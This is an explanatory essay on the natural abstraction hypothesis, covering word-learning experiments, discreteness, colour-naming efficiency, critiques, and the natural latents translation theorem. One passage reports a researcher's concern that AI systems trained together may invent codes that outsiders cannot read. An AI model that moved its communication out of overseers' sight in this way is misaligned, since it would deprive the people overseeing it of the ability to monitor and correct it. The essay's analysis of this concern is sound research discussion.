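Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum studied how people choose from such a shortlist in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (2007). They showed adults and preschool children one or three examples of a made-up word such as "fep". The three examples might be Dalmatians, dogs of different breeds, or different animals. Participants then picked other feps from 24 objects, including more Dalmatians, other dogs, other animals, and unrelated things such as vegetables. After seeing one Dalmatian, people often accepted other dogs too, but after seeing three, they mostly kept to Dalmatians.

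The psychologists' explanation is that three Dalmatians in a row would be a suspicious coincidence if "fep" meant "dog". Suppose there are 20 times as many dogs as Dalmatians, and before seeing any examples you think "dog" is 50 times as likely a meaning as "Dalmatian". One Dalmatian favours the narrower meaning by a factor of 20, so "dog" is still 2.5 times as likely. Three Dalmatians favour it by a factor of 20³, or 8,000, so "Dalmatian" becomes 160 times as likely as "dog".

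Another team later found that the effect disappeared when people saw the examples one at a time. Molly Lewis and Michael Frank ran 12 more experiments with 600 participants for *Still Suspicious* (2018). They concluded that the effect survives a change in timing but depends on whether people see the one-example or the three-example trials first.

The experiment shows that people choose quickly and sensibly from a few candidate meanings, but it doesn't show where the candidates come from, because Xu and Tenenbaum took them from people. They asked adults to rate how similar the objects were, turned the ratings into a tree of nested groups, and used those groups as the possible meanings in their model.

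Wentworth's argument has the same gap. He told AXRP that people must have "some sort of prior notion" of which things are likely to have words. But any shortlist would work if teacher and pupil shared it. If everyone were born with the same 1,000 arbitrary categories, they could still learn each other's words from about 10 examples. In the same interview, Filan described the work of Jakob Foerster, an Oxford researcher who worries that AI systems trained together will invent arbitrary codes that outsiders can't read. Filan and Wentworth both thought of the dance honey bees use to direct one another to food. Bees can follow it because they share a code, but other species wouldn't necessarily arrive at the same one.

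So the argument from word learning shows only that people agree with each other. There is some reason to think that the world also shapes their concepts. Children easily learn words for bicycles and telephones, which didn't exist when the human brain evolved, so the shortlist of meanings that children consider can't be fixed in advance and has to come from a general method applied to whatever they see. But that method might reflect human eyes and hands, for example by favouring solid objects that a person can pick up. Separating the influence of the world from that of the human body would require studying learners with a different history, which is one reason to compare people with trained networks.

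### Speed, temperature and everything in between

A short list of candidates is not enough if each candidate has many near-copies, so Wentworth also relies on *discreteness*, the claim that natural abstractions have gaps between them instead of forming a continuum.

Chan, Lang and Jenner explain the idea with a rotating gear. Let ω be its speed of rotation and T its temperature. One learner might track ω and another T, but a third could track the mixture

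ω^α × T^β

for any numbers α and β. With α = 1 and β = 0 the mixture is simply the speed, and with α = 0 and β = 1 it is the temperature. Changing α and β gradually produces an endless series of other quantities, each of which keeps slightly different information about the gear. If discreteness holds, learners use speed and temperature and ignore nearly all the mixtures. The three add that some ambiguity is likely to remain around each abstraction, since learners differ in what they want and where they live, but the claim is that it is too small for neighbouring abstractions to run together.

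Without gaps, a word could not pick out a single concept. Suppose your idea of "fast" depends on ω, and mine on ω × T^0.01. If a gear warms up from 300 to 310 kelvin at a constant speed, my quantity rises by only 0.03%. We could point at many gears without discovering that we meant different things. More examples would narrow the range of possible values for β, but never to a single value.

Wentworth answers that nobody has the second concept. If no natural abstraction lies arbitrarily close to another, a rough description is enough to identify one. He expects that two people will never have intuitive notions of snow that are almost, but not quite, the same. They may well define snow differently, but he regards definitions as rough attempts to describe a concept that people already have. When microscopes revealed that wood is made of cells, people kept their concept of a tree and learned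 something new about trees, rather than adopting a new concept of "cell-trees".

No theorem supports discreteness, and the redundancy definition can't provide it. You can work out a gear's speed and temperature from any small patch of it, and so any mixture of the two. Chan, Lang and Jenner accept this, and don't claim that every function of redundant information is a natural abstraction. Two different mixtures will usually carry exactly the same information as speed and temperature, much as the gas had two equivalent trios of variables.

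Something other than information must therefore make speed and temperature special. They may be special because they have separate causes. A motor changes the speed and a flame changes the temperature, so anyone who tracked a mixture of the two quantities would have to learn how both the motor and the flame affect it. But the causes are not fully separate, because a fast gear also heats up through friction. Nobody has turned this idea into a theorem about natural abstractions either.

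Wentworth uses an analogy to defend the claim that abstractions are discrete. He imagines a scatter of points in six clumps, arranged in two rows of three. One clustering program might find all six clumps, while others might find the three columns, the two rows or a single large clump. The programs will draw slightly different boundaries, but there is no continuous range of answers between six clumps and one.

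A commenter considered a different kind of data, a photograph of a dog compressed to a palette of 100 colours with as little error as possible. By analogy, the commenter asked, shouldn't concepts vary smoothly with small changes in a learner's values, senses, methods and surroundings?

Each analogy fits some subjects. Living animals come in clumps because the species that once linked cats to dogs are extinct, but hills grade into mountains without a gap. Discreteness therefore probably holds in some areas of human thought and not in others. The argument from word learning doesn't show which, since people learn both "cat" and "hill" without much trouble.

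### Charlie Steiner's objection

Charlie Steiner, another alignment writer, worries that there are too many natural abstractions. His example is human values. People have many ways of talking about one another, built from different basic ideas, and they call more than one of the resulting concepts "human values". Values may or may not be natural abstractions, but Steiner's point also applies to much simpler concepts.

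The size of a city could mean the number of people inside the official limits, in the continuous built-up area, or in the whole region that commutes to the centre. All three help predict traffic, rents and the number of hospitals. Tokyo is large and Reykjavik is small by all three, so a learner can't tell from a few examples like these which one the speaker has in mind.

*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions*, a short forum post whose author calls it "unconfident", replies that naturalness comes in degrees. A concept is more natural if more of the learning methods that work efficiently in our universe favour it, or if it has a simpler form inside most efficient models of the universe. On this view, we should expect AI systems to use the most natural of many similar concepts. The post also proposes weighting learning methods by their efficiency, although the formula as written gives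 the less efficient ones more weight, presumably by mistake.

The post suggests that the most natural version of human values is a minimal one containing only what the different versions share. A commenter found this puzzling, because if learners end up with a different concept from the one people wanted, the abundance of concepts looks like an obstacle after all.

Ranking the versions also doesn't create gaps between them. The most natural notion of city size might beat the second by a tiny margin, and a small change in the weights could reverse the order. The reply would work if one version were far ahead of the rest, but that would amount to discreteness, which Steiner doubts.

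### People who have never seen snow

If human concepts come from the world, people who live in the same world should have similar ones. Several readers of the 2021 post replied that people's concepts often differ, even though all human brains are built in much the same way.

Wentworth's main reply uses snow as an example. Prehistoric people on an island near the equator would probably never have seen snow, so they would have had no concept of it. But he says they would immediately recognise it as a thing if you took them somewhere snowy. People's experience and needs determine which natural abstractions they pick up, but not which ones are available. Aliens with no interest in the surface of the Earth would likewise have no concept of a tree.

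This reply gives up the *unique* version of the hypothesis, that all learners reach one natural set of concepts. It keeps the *useful* version, that learners draw different parts from a limited set. It also predicts that people who lack a natural concept will acquire it quickly once they encounter what it describes. The snow case is what Wentworth would expect, not an experimental result, and the readers' examples fit the prediction to different degrees.

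One of them concerns traditional Pacific navigation. The commenter called it Polynesian, but the best-known account, by the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, describes Micronesian navigators. To sail from one island to another, they imagine a third island off to the side and track its direction relative to the stars during the voyage. Some Western anthropologists thought this third island was an emergency refuge, but it may not exist. The navigators found it extremely hard to understand what an overhead chart represents.

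The two systems seem to track the same thing. If the third island lies a distance d to the side of a straight course, and its direction is θ degrees away from straight sideways, then the canoe is d × tan θ from the point where the island would be level with it. If d = 50 km and θ = 45°, that distance is also 50 km. A navigator who watches the angle and a captain who measures the distance on a chart therefore have the same information, and by the standard used for the gas they have the same summary. But the standard also requires the translation to be easy, and trained observers on both sides struggled with it, so snow is a misleading model for concepts that belong to a skill.

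Another reader pointed out that some ancient cultures had no concept of zero. The snow reply is convincing here, because schoolchildren everywhere now learn zero. It seems to have always been available as an abstraction, even though many people hadn't yet learned it. The reader drew a less comfortable conclusion, that an advanced AI might have equally natural concepts that nobody today has thought of.

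It is harder to say what zero summarises. As another reader noticed, numbers aren't redundant in the way a gear's speed is, because you can't find the number three by examining just a rug, a sweater or a bottle. Wentworth told AXRP that mathematical ideas are clearly very natural abstractions, but that his framework "does not handle that at all". He expects that category theory, a very general branch of mathematics, will eventually extend it to cover them. For now, numbers are a large group of human concepts that seem as natural as any but don't fit the definition.

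One reader raised a different problem, that people reshape their concepts to suit their purposes, and gave an example from American law. The law once held that people who owned land also owned everything above it, to an indefinite height. After the aeroplane was invented, this would have let landowners forbid flights over their fields, so the law changed.

Wentworth thinks only the definition changed. People are bad at drawing exact boundaries around their concepts, so lawyers have to redraw them when a new case comes up. This is plausible for ownership, since hardly anyone in 1850 had an opinion about flights at 10,000 metres. But the same reply could be given whenever a concept appears to change. Testing it would require a way to find out what people's concept was without relying on how they defined it.

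The most serious counterexample is probably "justice". A commenter argued that a human concept can be natural only if it depends mostly on the thing it describes. The concept of a tree seems likely to meet that condition, but human ideas about justice probably also depend on social instincts, which are complicated and came out of a long, chaotic evolutionary history. If that history had gone differently, people might have had a different concept and found it just as obvious. There may be a simpler notion of fairness that any group of cooperating agents would discover, but it needn't be the one people have.

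Wentworth can reply that instincts only select from a set that exists independently of them, but he would need to show that this is true of justice. The commenter suggested a different answer, and Wentworth agreed with it. Once influential people act on a concept, it becomes useful for predicting distant events, however arbitrary its origin. For example, an alien studying the Earth would need our idea of justice to predict who goes to prison.

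This makes justice a natural abstraction of a world with humans in it. It also makes the claim easier to satisfy. If a social concept counts as natural because people act on it, almost every social concept will qualify, and we will learn little about whether a mind that knew nothing of human society would find it useful.

### Whales, fish and star signs

Wentworth accepts that people have some unnatural concepts. When Filan asked him about whales, which some biblical texts seem to treat as fish, he said the hypothesis doesn't have to hold "a hundred percent of the time". He also mentioned words under social pressure to be bad abstractions, especially in politics.

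He didn't think whales were an example, though. Clusters can overlap, and they can have well-defined centres without sharp edges. A whale is at the edge of the fish cluster, and you can learn a good deal about its body shape by studying fish. It also belongs to the mammal cluster, which is more useful to biologists because they mostly want to know about its metabolism and genes. Once they could read DNA, classification by descent became the natural choice for most purposes. Ancient writers who called whales fish had found a real cluster, but they knew less about what else whales share with other animals.

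He looks for confusion as a sign that a word has no natural abstraction behind it. People who use such a word will keep misunderstanding one another, because no two of them have quite the same concept. This test can miss some of these words. Everyone who knows the dates agrees on who is a Leo, so the word causes no confusion, but knowing that someone is a Leo tells you almost nothing about them except roughly when their birthday is.

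Another of his rough tests works better here. He asks whether people can usually tell what he means from a few examples, without a formal definition. This test rejects "Leo", because nobody who met three Leos would work out what they had in common. But it would also reject "electron", one of the best abstractions in science, because nobody learns the concept by looking at a few electrons. The test also measures what people find easy to learn, so it can't distinguish a natural concept from one that merely suits the human brain.

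### Colour words as compressed messages

*Efficient Compression in Color Naming and Its Evolution* (Noga Zaslavsky, Charles Kemp, Terry Regier and Naftali Tishby, 2018) reports a well-known test of whether human categories are efficient summaries, using measurement instead of examples. It treats a colour word as a short message from which a listener has to work out the colour a speaker has in mind.

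A vocabulary has a cost and a benefit, and both can be measured in bits. Let M be the colour as the speaker has it in mind, W the word and U the actual colour. The cost is the *complexity* I(M; W), which is how much a word reveals about what the speaker has in mind. If there are eight equally common colours and two words that cover four colours each, the complexity is one bit. With a separate word for every colour it is three bits. The benefit is the *accuracy* I(W; U), which is how much the word tells the listener about the actual colour. The best vocabularies are those that minimise

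I(M; W) − β I(W; U),

where β sets how much accuracy is worth. Each value of β gives a different best vocabulary, from a single word for everything to a long list of fine distinctions. This method, the *information bottleneck*, is a close relative of Wentworth's idea of a summary, since both discard detail and keep what is needed to predict something else.

The four researchers compared these ideal vocabularies with those of English and the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages without a long written tradition named 330 coloured chips. The real vocabularies came close to the theoretical limit, and small changes in β accounted for much of the difference between languages. The theory also correctly predicted that the boundaries between colour words would be soft.

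This is good evidence that a set of everyday concepts compresses information efficiently. It fits the useful version of the hypothesis better than the unique one, because languages with few colour words and those with many are both near the limit. The evidence on discreteness is mixed. As β rises, new categories appear at distinct points, but the colours form a continuum and the categories shade into one another.

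The result is weaker evidence that colour words summarise the world. The researchers measured the distance between colours in a space designed to match human vision, so the words compress what people see. The efficiency could also have come from how people use language. Emil Carlsson, Devdatt Dubhashi and Terry Regier simulated this in 2023 with artificial agents that learned colour words from earlier generations and used them to communicate. The agents developed efficient vocabularies similar to human ones, but less clearly when they only learned or only communicated.

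Edward Gibson and colleagues had already linked colour vocabulary to the world outside the eye in *Color Naming Across Languages Reflects Color Use* (2017). Across the same 110 languages, people communicate warm colours such as red and yellow more precisely than cool ones such as blue and green. In a large collection of photographs, the objects that people had marked as important tended to be warmer in colour than their backgrounds. This suggests that vocabularies are most precise where precision helps people talk about objects. But people chose which objects mattered, and they all saw them with the same three types of colour receptor. Many birds have four, so an equally efficient vocabulary for birds might group the same berries and leaves differently.

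## Why would different learners converge, and on what exactly?

Convergence has to hold for learners as different as a bird, a person and a trained network. *Convergence of abstractions*, a short overview by the research group Dovetail, notes that people share abstractions such as "cat" and "pain" but may disagree about whether a colour is blue or green, or how "freedom" applies to a case. When they disagree, someone may be mistaken, or they may just have different goals. Wentworth thinks that capable learners have little choice about their abstractions, because the alternatives either require too many resources or give wrong predictions.

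### Cheap and correct

He argues that nearly every goal concerns something at a distance from the learner, at least in time, because actions take time to have effects. Only information that is relevant at a distance can help with such a goal, and a good summary holds nearly all of that information. A farmer, a sailor and a pilot want different things, but all three need to know where a storm is and which way it is moving, and none of them can use the path of a single raindrop.

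Wentworth set out the rest of the argument in a discussion under *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024), a LessWrong post that rejects convergence. He described two ways a learner can do without natural abstractions. It can reason about the low-level details, which gives correct answers but takes a very large amount of computation, or it can use an abstraction that doesn't match the world, which makes its predictions wrong. He concluded that "both cheap and correct" reasoning uses natural abstractions.

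The 100-bit chain shows how large the difference in cost can be. Suppose three learners have to predict the row 20 steps ahead.

- One keeps a table with a separate prediction for every possible starting row. The table needs 2¹⁰⁰ entries, or more than 10³⁰.
- Another tracks a single noisy bit. Its table has only two entries, but they are almost useless, because the bit carries about 0.0001 bits of information about the later row.
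- The last tracks the copied bit. Its table also has two entries, and it misses less than 0.01 bits of what the enormous table provides.

The enormous table takes too much memory and the noisy bit predicts poorly, so a learner that has little memory and needs good predictions is left with only the copied bit.

A commenter on the post linked the argument to *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of agents with different final goals to seek the same means, such as money or energy. On this view, a few factors in a shared environment control many of its long-term conditions. Agents with long-term goals want to control those factors, so they need concepts for them.

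The argument is sound within limits, but it relies on the strong version of abstractability. If no small summary holds most of the far-away information, as may be true of a legal system, then there is no easy way to reason correctly. The effort a method takes also varies between learners. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers is hard for a person and trivial for a computer chip, so the easiest correct method for one may not be the easiest for the other. Wentworth himself claims only that natural abstractions take far less effort "in some sense".

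### Weak, middle and strong versions

The argument also leaves open how much two learners will have in common. In the weakest version of convergence, the *useful* version, learners use subsets of the same limited set of abstractions, so they can still differ a lot. If the world had 10,000 natural abstractions and two learners each picked 3,000 at random, they would share only about 900.

In a stronger version, any capable, general-purpose learner can also acquire any member of the set. Each of the two learners could then pick up the other's 2,100 unfamiliar concepts when it needed them. In the strongest version, the *unique* one, all learners actually use the same set.

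| Version | What it allows | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (useful): learners use parts of one limited set | Two learners with few concepts in common | Learners whose concepts don't come from any limited set |
| Middle: capable learners can acquire any member of the set | Two learners that use different concepts until they need each other's | A capable learner that meets what a natural concept describes, needs the concept and still can't learn it |
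| Strong (unique): all learners use the same set | Only slight differences between two learners' versions of a concept | Two learners with clearly different concepts |

The strong version is false if it covers all people. A reader of *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* called that version "pretty much false", since even researchers within one academic field come up with different abstractions. This objection doesn't refute the other two versions, and neither did the case of snow.

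Wentworth's view commits him to the middle version. He expects weaker or narrower learners to use various subsets of the natural abstractions in their environment. He says a fully general and capable learner must be *able* to use nearly all of them, though it may learn some only when it needs them.

None of the three versions mentions far-away information, so on their own they are claims of mere agreement.

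### Thirty-six pixels

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when learners share abstractions, it is almost entirely because the learners are similar, not because the world has natural abstractions. The post considers four differences between learners and argues that each changes what they learn.

Differences in sensors are the simplest reason learners might form different concepts. If two systems are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one, only the first will form a concept of blue. The environment matters too. Someone who lives on North Sentinel Island, whose people avoid contact with the outside world, probably has no concept of a laptop. A learner's physical limits can also prevent it from forming an abstraction. The post imagines a tarantula that attends lectures on Bulgarian history and becomes president of Bulgaria, but still has no good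 abstraction for "Bulgaria".

A defender of the hypothesis could object that the two learners in all these cases were too different, so the post describes a small game in which almost everything can stay the same for both learners. The world is a 6-by-6 grid of black and white pixels. An agent sees the whole grid, moves a cursor one square at a time, and can flip the colour of the pixel under the cursor. After a million time steps, it scores one point for each black pixel in the top half and one for each white pixel in the bottom half. The grid then resets to a random arrangement and the game starts again.

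One perfect strategy has a separate rule for each colour at each position, which makes 72 rules. Another needs only four rules, such as "if the cursor is in the top half and the pixel is white, flip it". The shorter program uses the abstractions "top half" and "bottom half", while the longer one uses no abstractions. Two systems could therefore play equally well but have different concepts because only one was trained with a penalty on long programs.

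Two systems could have the same grid, the same view of it and the same pressure towards short programs, but different scoring rules. System A plays the game above. System B scores a point for each white pixel on the outer rim and each black pixel in the inner 4-by-4 square. System A should learn about halves, while System B should learn "rim" and "inner square" and would not need the concept of halves. This is a thought experiment, and the post reports no trained systems, but the outcome is hard to doubt.

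These cases lead to the post's main objection. Defenders of the hypothesis have to say that learners will converge if they have similar sensors, environments, selection pressures and goals. With enough such conditions, the claim approaches what the post calls the "Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis", that learners will converge if they are exactly the same in every respect.

A commenter replied that halves and rims belong to the scoring rules, not to the world of the game. If both systems played on one board, each would become part of the other's world. They would want opposite colours for 18 of the 36 pixels: the 10 rim pixels in the top half and the 8 inner pixels in the bottom half. System A would keep seeing the rim pixels in the top half turn white again, and it would need the concept of a rim to predict where this would happen next.

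The game has a more basic limitation as a test of Wentworth's claim. Its pixels start out random and independent, and they change only when an agent flips them. Like the chain without noise, this world has no summary smaller than its full state, so abstractability fails and there is nothing for learners to converge on. If each half of the grid instead started out mostly one colour, and the agent could see only a few pixels at a time, "top half" would help System B guess the colours of hidden pixels, even though its score has nothing to do with halves. The original game therefore shows that goals can supply concepts where the world has no natural ones, but not that goals would override natural concepts where they exist.

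### Wentworth's reply

Wentworth replied to each of the post's four conditions and accepted only one outright, that learners need mostly the same environment. We would learn little about the hypothesis from seeing them form different abstractions in different environments.

He doesn't think learners need similar sensors to converge, but he expects that the more their sensors differ, the more capable they would have to be. People can't see infrared, ultraviolet, microwaves or radio waves, but all of these became useful abstractions for us as our abilities grew. Another commenter mentioned deaf-blind people, who can use the same abstractions as everyone else. Some of them follow speech by resting a hand on the speaker's face, a method called Tadoma. Their case is good evidence that concepts can survive a large change of senses, but weaker evidence that the world alone supplies them, because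 deaf-blind people have human brains and other people teach them.

Wentworth rejected the remaining two conditions, which would require learners to have similar goals, selection pressures or constraints. He called a failure to converge despite such differences "one of the most canonical things which would falsify" the hypothesis. But he did require that the goals and pressures, together with the environment, reward fairly general-purpose abilities, and that the system acquire those abilities.

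He also said that finding agents that use a continuum of abstractions could count against the hypothesis, even if those agents are weaker learners. Similar senses and goals should lead weaker learners to use similar subsets of the natural abstractions, but all the abstractions they use should still come from a discrete set.

Wentworth explained the reason for requiring general ability in a published conversation with Martín Soto, another alignment researcher. He asked Soto to imagine a game in which players learn how to win only when it is well under way. Until then, it makes sense to gather resources, information and tools that would be useful for many possible aims. A learner in that position needs many abstractions and the ability to acquire new ones as it finds out more about its goal.

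This explains why the two pixel systems don't worry him. Neither needs any general ability, because each has one fixed rule to satisfy. But uncertainty about the goal doesn't produce abstractions by itself. Suppose a system had to record information about the grid before it learned which rule it had to satisfy. If only the two rules above were possible, it could record how many pixels were black in each of four regions (the rim and the inner square, each split into top and bottom), but if any rule were possible, it would have to record all 36 pixels. In a gas, by contrast, a learner with an unknown goal in the distant future needs to record only energy, particle number and volume, because nothing else it could measure will still be useful.

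One of the post's complaints still holds after the reply. Humans now understand the honeybees' dance, but only because some people wanted to and studied it for years. If the hypothesis means that one learner can acquire another's concepts through deliberate effort, then it is misleading to say that learners "naturally converge". The middle and strong versions of the hypothesis differ on this point, but general statements of it often don't separate the two.

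### How capable is capable enough?

Wentworth's provisos could make the hypothesis impossible to refute. He says that full generality and capability require the ability to use nearly all the natural abstractions. If this is part of his definition of "capable", a learner that lacks the abstractions isn't capable, and no counterexample can exist. If it is a prediction, testing it requires measuring a learner's capability without looking at its concepts.

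His description of the learners he has in mind doesn't solve the problem. Chan, Lang and Jenner reported in 2023 that his guess at the time was "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", which roughly means systems of many parts that evolution or training has improved in small steps. This avoids circularity because it defines learners by how they came about, but it still includes the tarantula.

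Performance is a more promising measure. Researchers could choose a set of tasks and a pass mark in advance, train systems with different goals and designs, and examine the concepts of only those that pass. But some tasks would select for human concepts from the start. Passing an exam on tree species, for example, requires something very like the human concept of a tree. It would be fairer to use a simulated world and tell the learner only at the end which distant low-level variable it has to predict.

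The pass mark is harder to justify, because a defender can always ask for a higher one. It seems better to drop it and treat the claim as predicting a trend. As learners with different goals and designs get better at a wide range of tasks, their concepts should become more alike. If their scores rose but their concepts didn't become more alike, that would count against convergence, and nobody would have to decide which learners were capable enough. Researchers can make such comparisons with trained networks.

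Alex Altair suggested also measuring the differences between goals. Perhaps small changes in a learner's goals change its abstractions only slightly, and only exponentially different goals would change them a lot. That would give "a wide variety of learners" a definite meaning. The post's author found the idea promising but knew of no work on it. So "capable enough" can be specified without circularity, but Wentworth has not yet done so, and until somebody does, it is unclear how his falsification conditions apply to any particular system.

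### Caring about a single particle

The conversation with Soto was mainly about whether even pressure and temperature depend on the observer. Soto began by suggesting that pressure is useful to people because they care about large-scale patterns. He thought someone who cared only about the exact position of one particle would have no use for it.

Wentworth disagreed. He argued that the gas's pressure, volume and temperature are still the right summary even if you want to know where the particle will be much later, because chaos prevents ordinary measurements of the gas now from improving on the prediction you would make from those three. He made an exception for someone who cares only about a very fine detail of the later position, such as its tenth binary digit. Nothing would help them predict it, so they would need no abstraction at all.

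Soto objected that pressure gives almost no information about where a given particle is, so someone who wanted to know that would surely track the particle itself. Wentworth answered that observers can't simply choose what to track, because their senses and instruments determine which states they can tell apart. They can only choose which of that information to discard.

This answer led to Soto's main point, which was that if natural abstractions summarise what an observer can measure, an observer with different senses may have different ones. Wentworth agreed.

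For the gas, this makes almost no practical difference. A molecule in ordinary air collides several billion times a second. Even if an error only doubled with each collision, predicting the molecule's path for a millionth of a second would require more than a thousand decimal places of precision. No creature or instrument could come close to that precision, so all possible observers are about equally unable to predict the path.

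Differences in senses matter more when the detail one observer misses is stable. Many flowers have ultraviolet markings that last for days and that bees can see but people can't. A bee's summary of a meadow could therefore include details missing from an unaided person's.

Wentworth again appeals to general ability. People built ultraviolet cameras and now have a concept of the markings. He expects the same to happen with stranger concepts. Even if an AI system came to care about some pattern of molecules, he thinks people could understand it once they paid attention to it. Soto found it reasonable that capable observers would extend their senses in this way until their early differences mattered little, but he wanted a more quantitative argument.

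He also considered defining a natural abstraction as a good summary for most observers on average. This definition would be of little use if different observers had very different summaries, so it leaves the same empirical question of how much the summaries overlap.

### Identical information that nobody can translate

To measure overlap, we need a way to decide when two learners have the same abstraction. In the gas example, they did if each could easily translate its summary into the other's. The theorems about natural abstractions use a weaker standard because they rely on information theory, which measures how much one variable could reveal about another but not how hard that information is to extract.

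Chan, Lang and Jenner illustrate the gap with a *one-way permutation*, a function that gives each input a different output and is easy to compute but practically impossible to run backwards. Cryptographers have candidates, but nobody has proved that any of them is one-way. One candidate takes a number x and returns the remainder when you divide gˣ by a large prime p, for a suitable choice of g.

With p = 11 and g = 2, the numbers from 1 to 10 become

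2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6, 1.

Every output appears exactly once, so the output determines x. Here you can look x up in the list. If p has 600 digits, a computer can still calculate the output quickly, but no publicly known method would let an ordinary computer recover a typical x in a reasonable time.

Suppose one learner stores x and another stores the scrambled version. Their mutual information is as high as possible, because each number determines the other. Yet the second learner can't feasibly recover x. If a third learner scrambled x with an unrelated one-way function, presumably neither it nor the second could decode the other's record, though all three would hold the same information.

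Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything this extreme. A learner has to use what it knows, and the need to reason with little computation gives it a reason to keep useful information in an accessible form. But information that is accessible to one learner may not be accessible to another, and translating between their representations can be harder than changing units without being as hard as breaking a cipher. Researchers who want to find a concept inside a network need the stricter standard, because they have to be able to recognise the concept. Chan, Lang and Jenner think a complete theory will have to describe how learners represent abstractions, and they mention an existing version of information theory that accounts for limits on computation.

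### The translation theorem of 2025

The most developed result on sharing concepts is a theorem about two agents, Alice and Bob, in *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025). Wentworth and Lorell start from a problem associated with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, that two models can make identical predictions but have completely different internal structures. They ask when Alice can still be certain that her concept is a function of Bob's, meaning that the value of his concept determines the value of hers.

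In the theorem, a concept is a *latent variable*, a quantity in a model that explains observations but isn't observed directly. For example, when someone rolls a die of unknown bias, the rolls are observations and the bias is a latent variable. Let X₁ and X₂ be two things that Alice and Bob both observe, such as the detailed states of two well-separated regions of a gas. Let A be Alice's latent variable and B be Bob's. The theorem has three assumptions.

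- Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂.
- They agree on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂.
- Each latent variable explains the whole connection between the two observations, which are independent once you know it, as the individual fish were given the statistics Λ.

The condition just described is called *mediation*. A latent variable satisfies a second condition, *redundancy*, if you can work out its value from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. A latent variable that satisfies both is a *natural latent*. The temperature of the gas comes very close to being one. You can work it out from either region, and once you know it, examining one region tells you nothing more about the other.

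According to the theorem, Alice can be sure that A is a function of any latent variable B that Bob might use within these assumptions if and only if A is a natural latent.

The "if" part has a short proof. For any fixed value of B, X₁ and X₂ are independent, by mediation. By redundancy, Alice can compute A from either X₁ or X₂ and get the same answer. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. So A has a single value for each value of B, which means B determines A.

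The "only if" part follows from two choices Bob could make. He could use the entire state of the first region, X₁, as his latent variable. This satisfies mediation, since someone who already knows X₁ can learn nothing more about it from X₂. For Alice's guarantee to cover this choice, A must be a function of X₁. Bob could equally have chosen X₂, so A must also be a function of X₂, and these two requirements together are exactly redundancy.

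The result also holds approximately, which matters because real natural latents are almost never exact. In an example from the paper, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two results usually match unless the coin is nearly fair. If every bias was equally likely beforehand, seeing the second batch of flips leaves her with an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias would leave her with no more than about 0.12 bits. If she knew neither, she would have one bit of uncertainty, because both sides would be equally likely.

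The guarantee gets weaker as the number of separate observations grows. Wentworth and Lorell therefore recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500 instead of as 1,000 separate observations.

### When a natural latent exists

The theorem guarantees Alice a translation only if a natural latent exists. An exact natural latent exists only when X₁ and X₂ share a quantity that you can compute from either one, and are independent once you know it. This is the deterministic constraint from the Telephone Theorem, with the added requirement that the shared quantity account for all the dependence between X₁ and X₂.

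In the 100-bit chain, let X₁ be the starting row and X₂ a later one. The copied bit always satisfies redundancy. After twenty steps, it also comes very close to satisfying mediation, because the noisy bits in the two rows share less than 0.01 bits of information. After one step, they share 52.6 bits, so the copied bit isn't close to being a natural latent. The theorem therefore fits Wentworth's older idea that natural abstractions are the information that remains at a distance.

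A single noisy bit and its copy one step later have no good natural latent. They agree 90% of the time, so they share about 0.53 bits of information. A constant latent variable would leave all of that shared information unexplained. Using the first bit as the latent variable would explain it, but knowing the second bit would still leave 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the latent variable. Both errors are large for a system that contains only two bits. Many everyday relationships are similarly loose, such as that between a person's height and their child's.

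### Why this isn't a proof of convergence

The theorem is about translating between models that already meet its conditions, and it doesn't show that any learning process will produce such models. Two trained networks may make somewhat different predictions. They may also divide up what they observe differently, which was the difficulty with the two particles on a line.

Even when all the conditions hold, Bob needn't have Alice's concept. He could use the complete state of one region of the gas as his latent variable. That state determines the temperature, so the theorem applies, but Bob may never have calculated an average or noticed that the regions have anything in common. He has the information that Alice calls temperature, mixed up with the positions of an enormous number of molecules.

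The theorem also uses the weaker standard of sameness. "A is a function of B" means that the value of B fixes the value of A, and a one-way permutation does this in both directions. Wentworth and Lorell say that natural latents ensure translation "in principle", and that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

They also say convergence "wasn't the main focus" of the paper, but offer two intuitive reasons to expect it. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the connection between two observations, so it should be useful to a system with a narrow channel somewhere between its inputs and its predictions. It is also the largest variable you can recover from either observation alone, which should suit a system that has to keep working when some of its inputs fail. These reasons make the argument that learners converge on whatever is correct and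 takes few resources to use more precise, but don't prove it.

A proof of convergence would be what Wentworth calls a *selection theorem*, a result showing that a system under a given pressure will develop a particular property. Here the pressure might be a type of training, and the property would be the use of natural abstractions. The 2023 review found no such theorem, and the translation theorem doesn't provide one. *Abstractions are not Natural* likewise argues that even if the universe has an objective set of abstractions, someone still needs to show that agents must use them to achieve their goals.

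One reviewer of *Natural Abstractions* said the programme needed more learning theory, the study of how much data and computation a task requires. Some abstractions may be easy to state but very hard to learn, and a theory that ignores learning can't identify them. The same reviewer conjectured that two suitable agents with similar information should eventually come to believe in the same world, but pointed out that this would leave open how each agent structures its beliefs.

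### Condensation and the random walk

A newer theory, Sam Eisenstat's condensation, extends the idea of translation to models with many concepts. *Condensation* (2025), which introduces the theory to LessWrong readers, describes the theory's goals and methods as similar to Wentworth's. Each latent variable in a model has a label listing the observations it contributes to. To reconstruct some of the observations, you look up every latent variable whose label includes any of them. A good condensation keeps the total information you have to look up close to the minimum, whichever observations you choose.

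Roughly, if two models both do this well enough, they will agree on what the concepts are. *Elementary condensation*, another post about the theory, compares this conclusion to the natural abstraction hypothesis. The two theories also have similar limits. *Condensation and relevance* explains that both assume the agents already agree on a few given variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments, and try to derive shared abstract concepts from that agreement.

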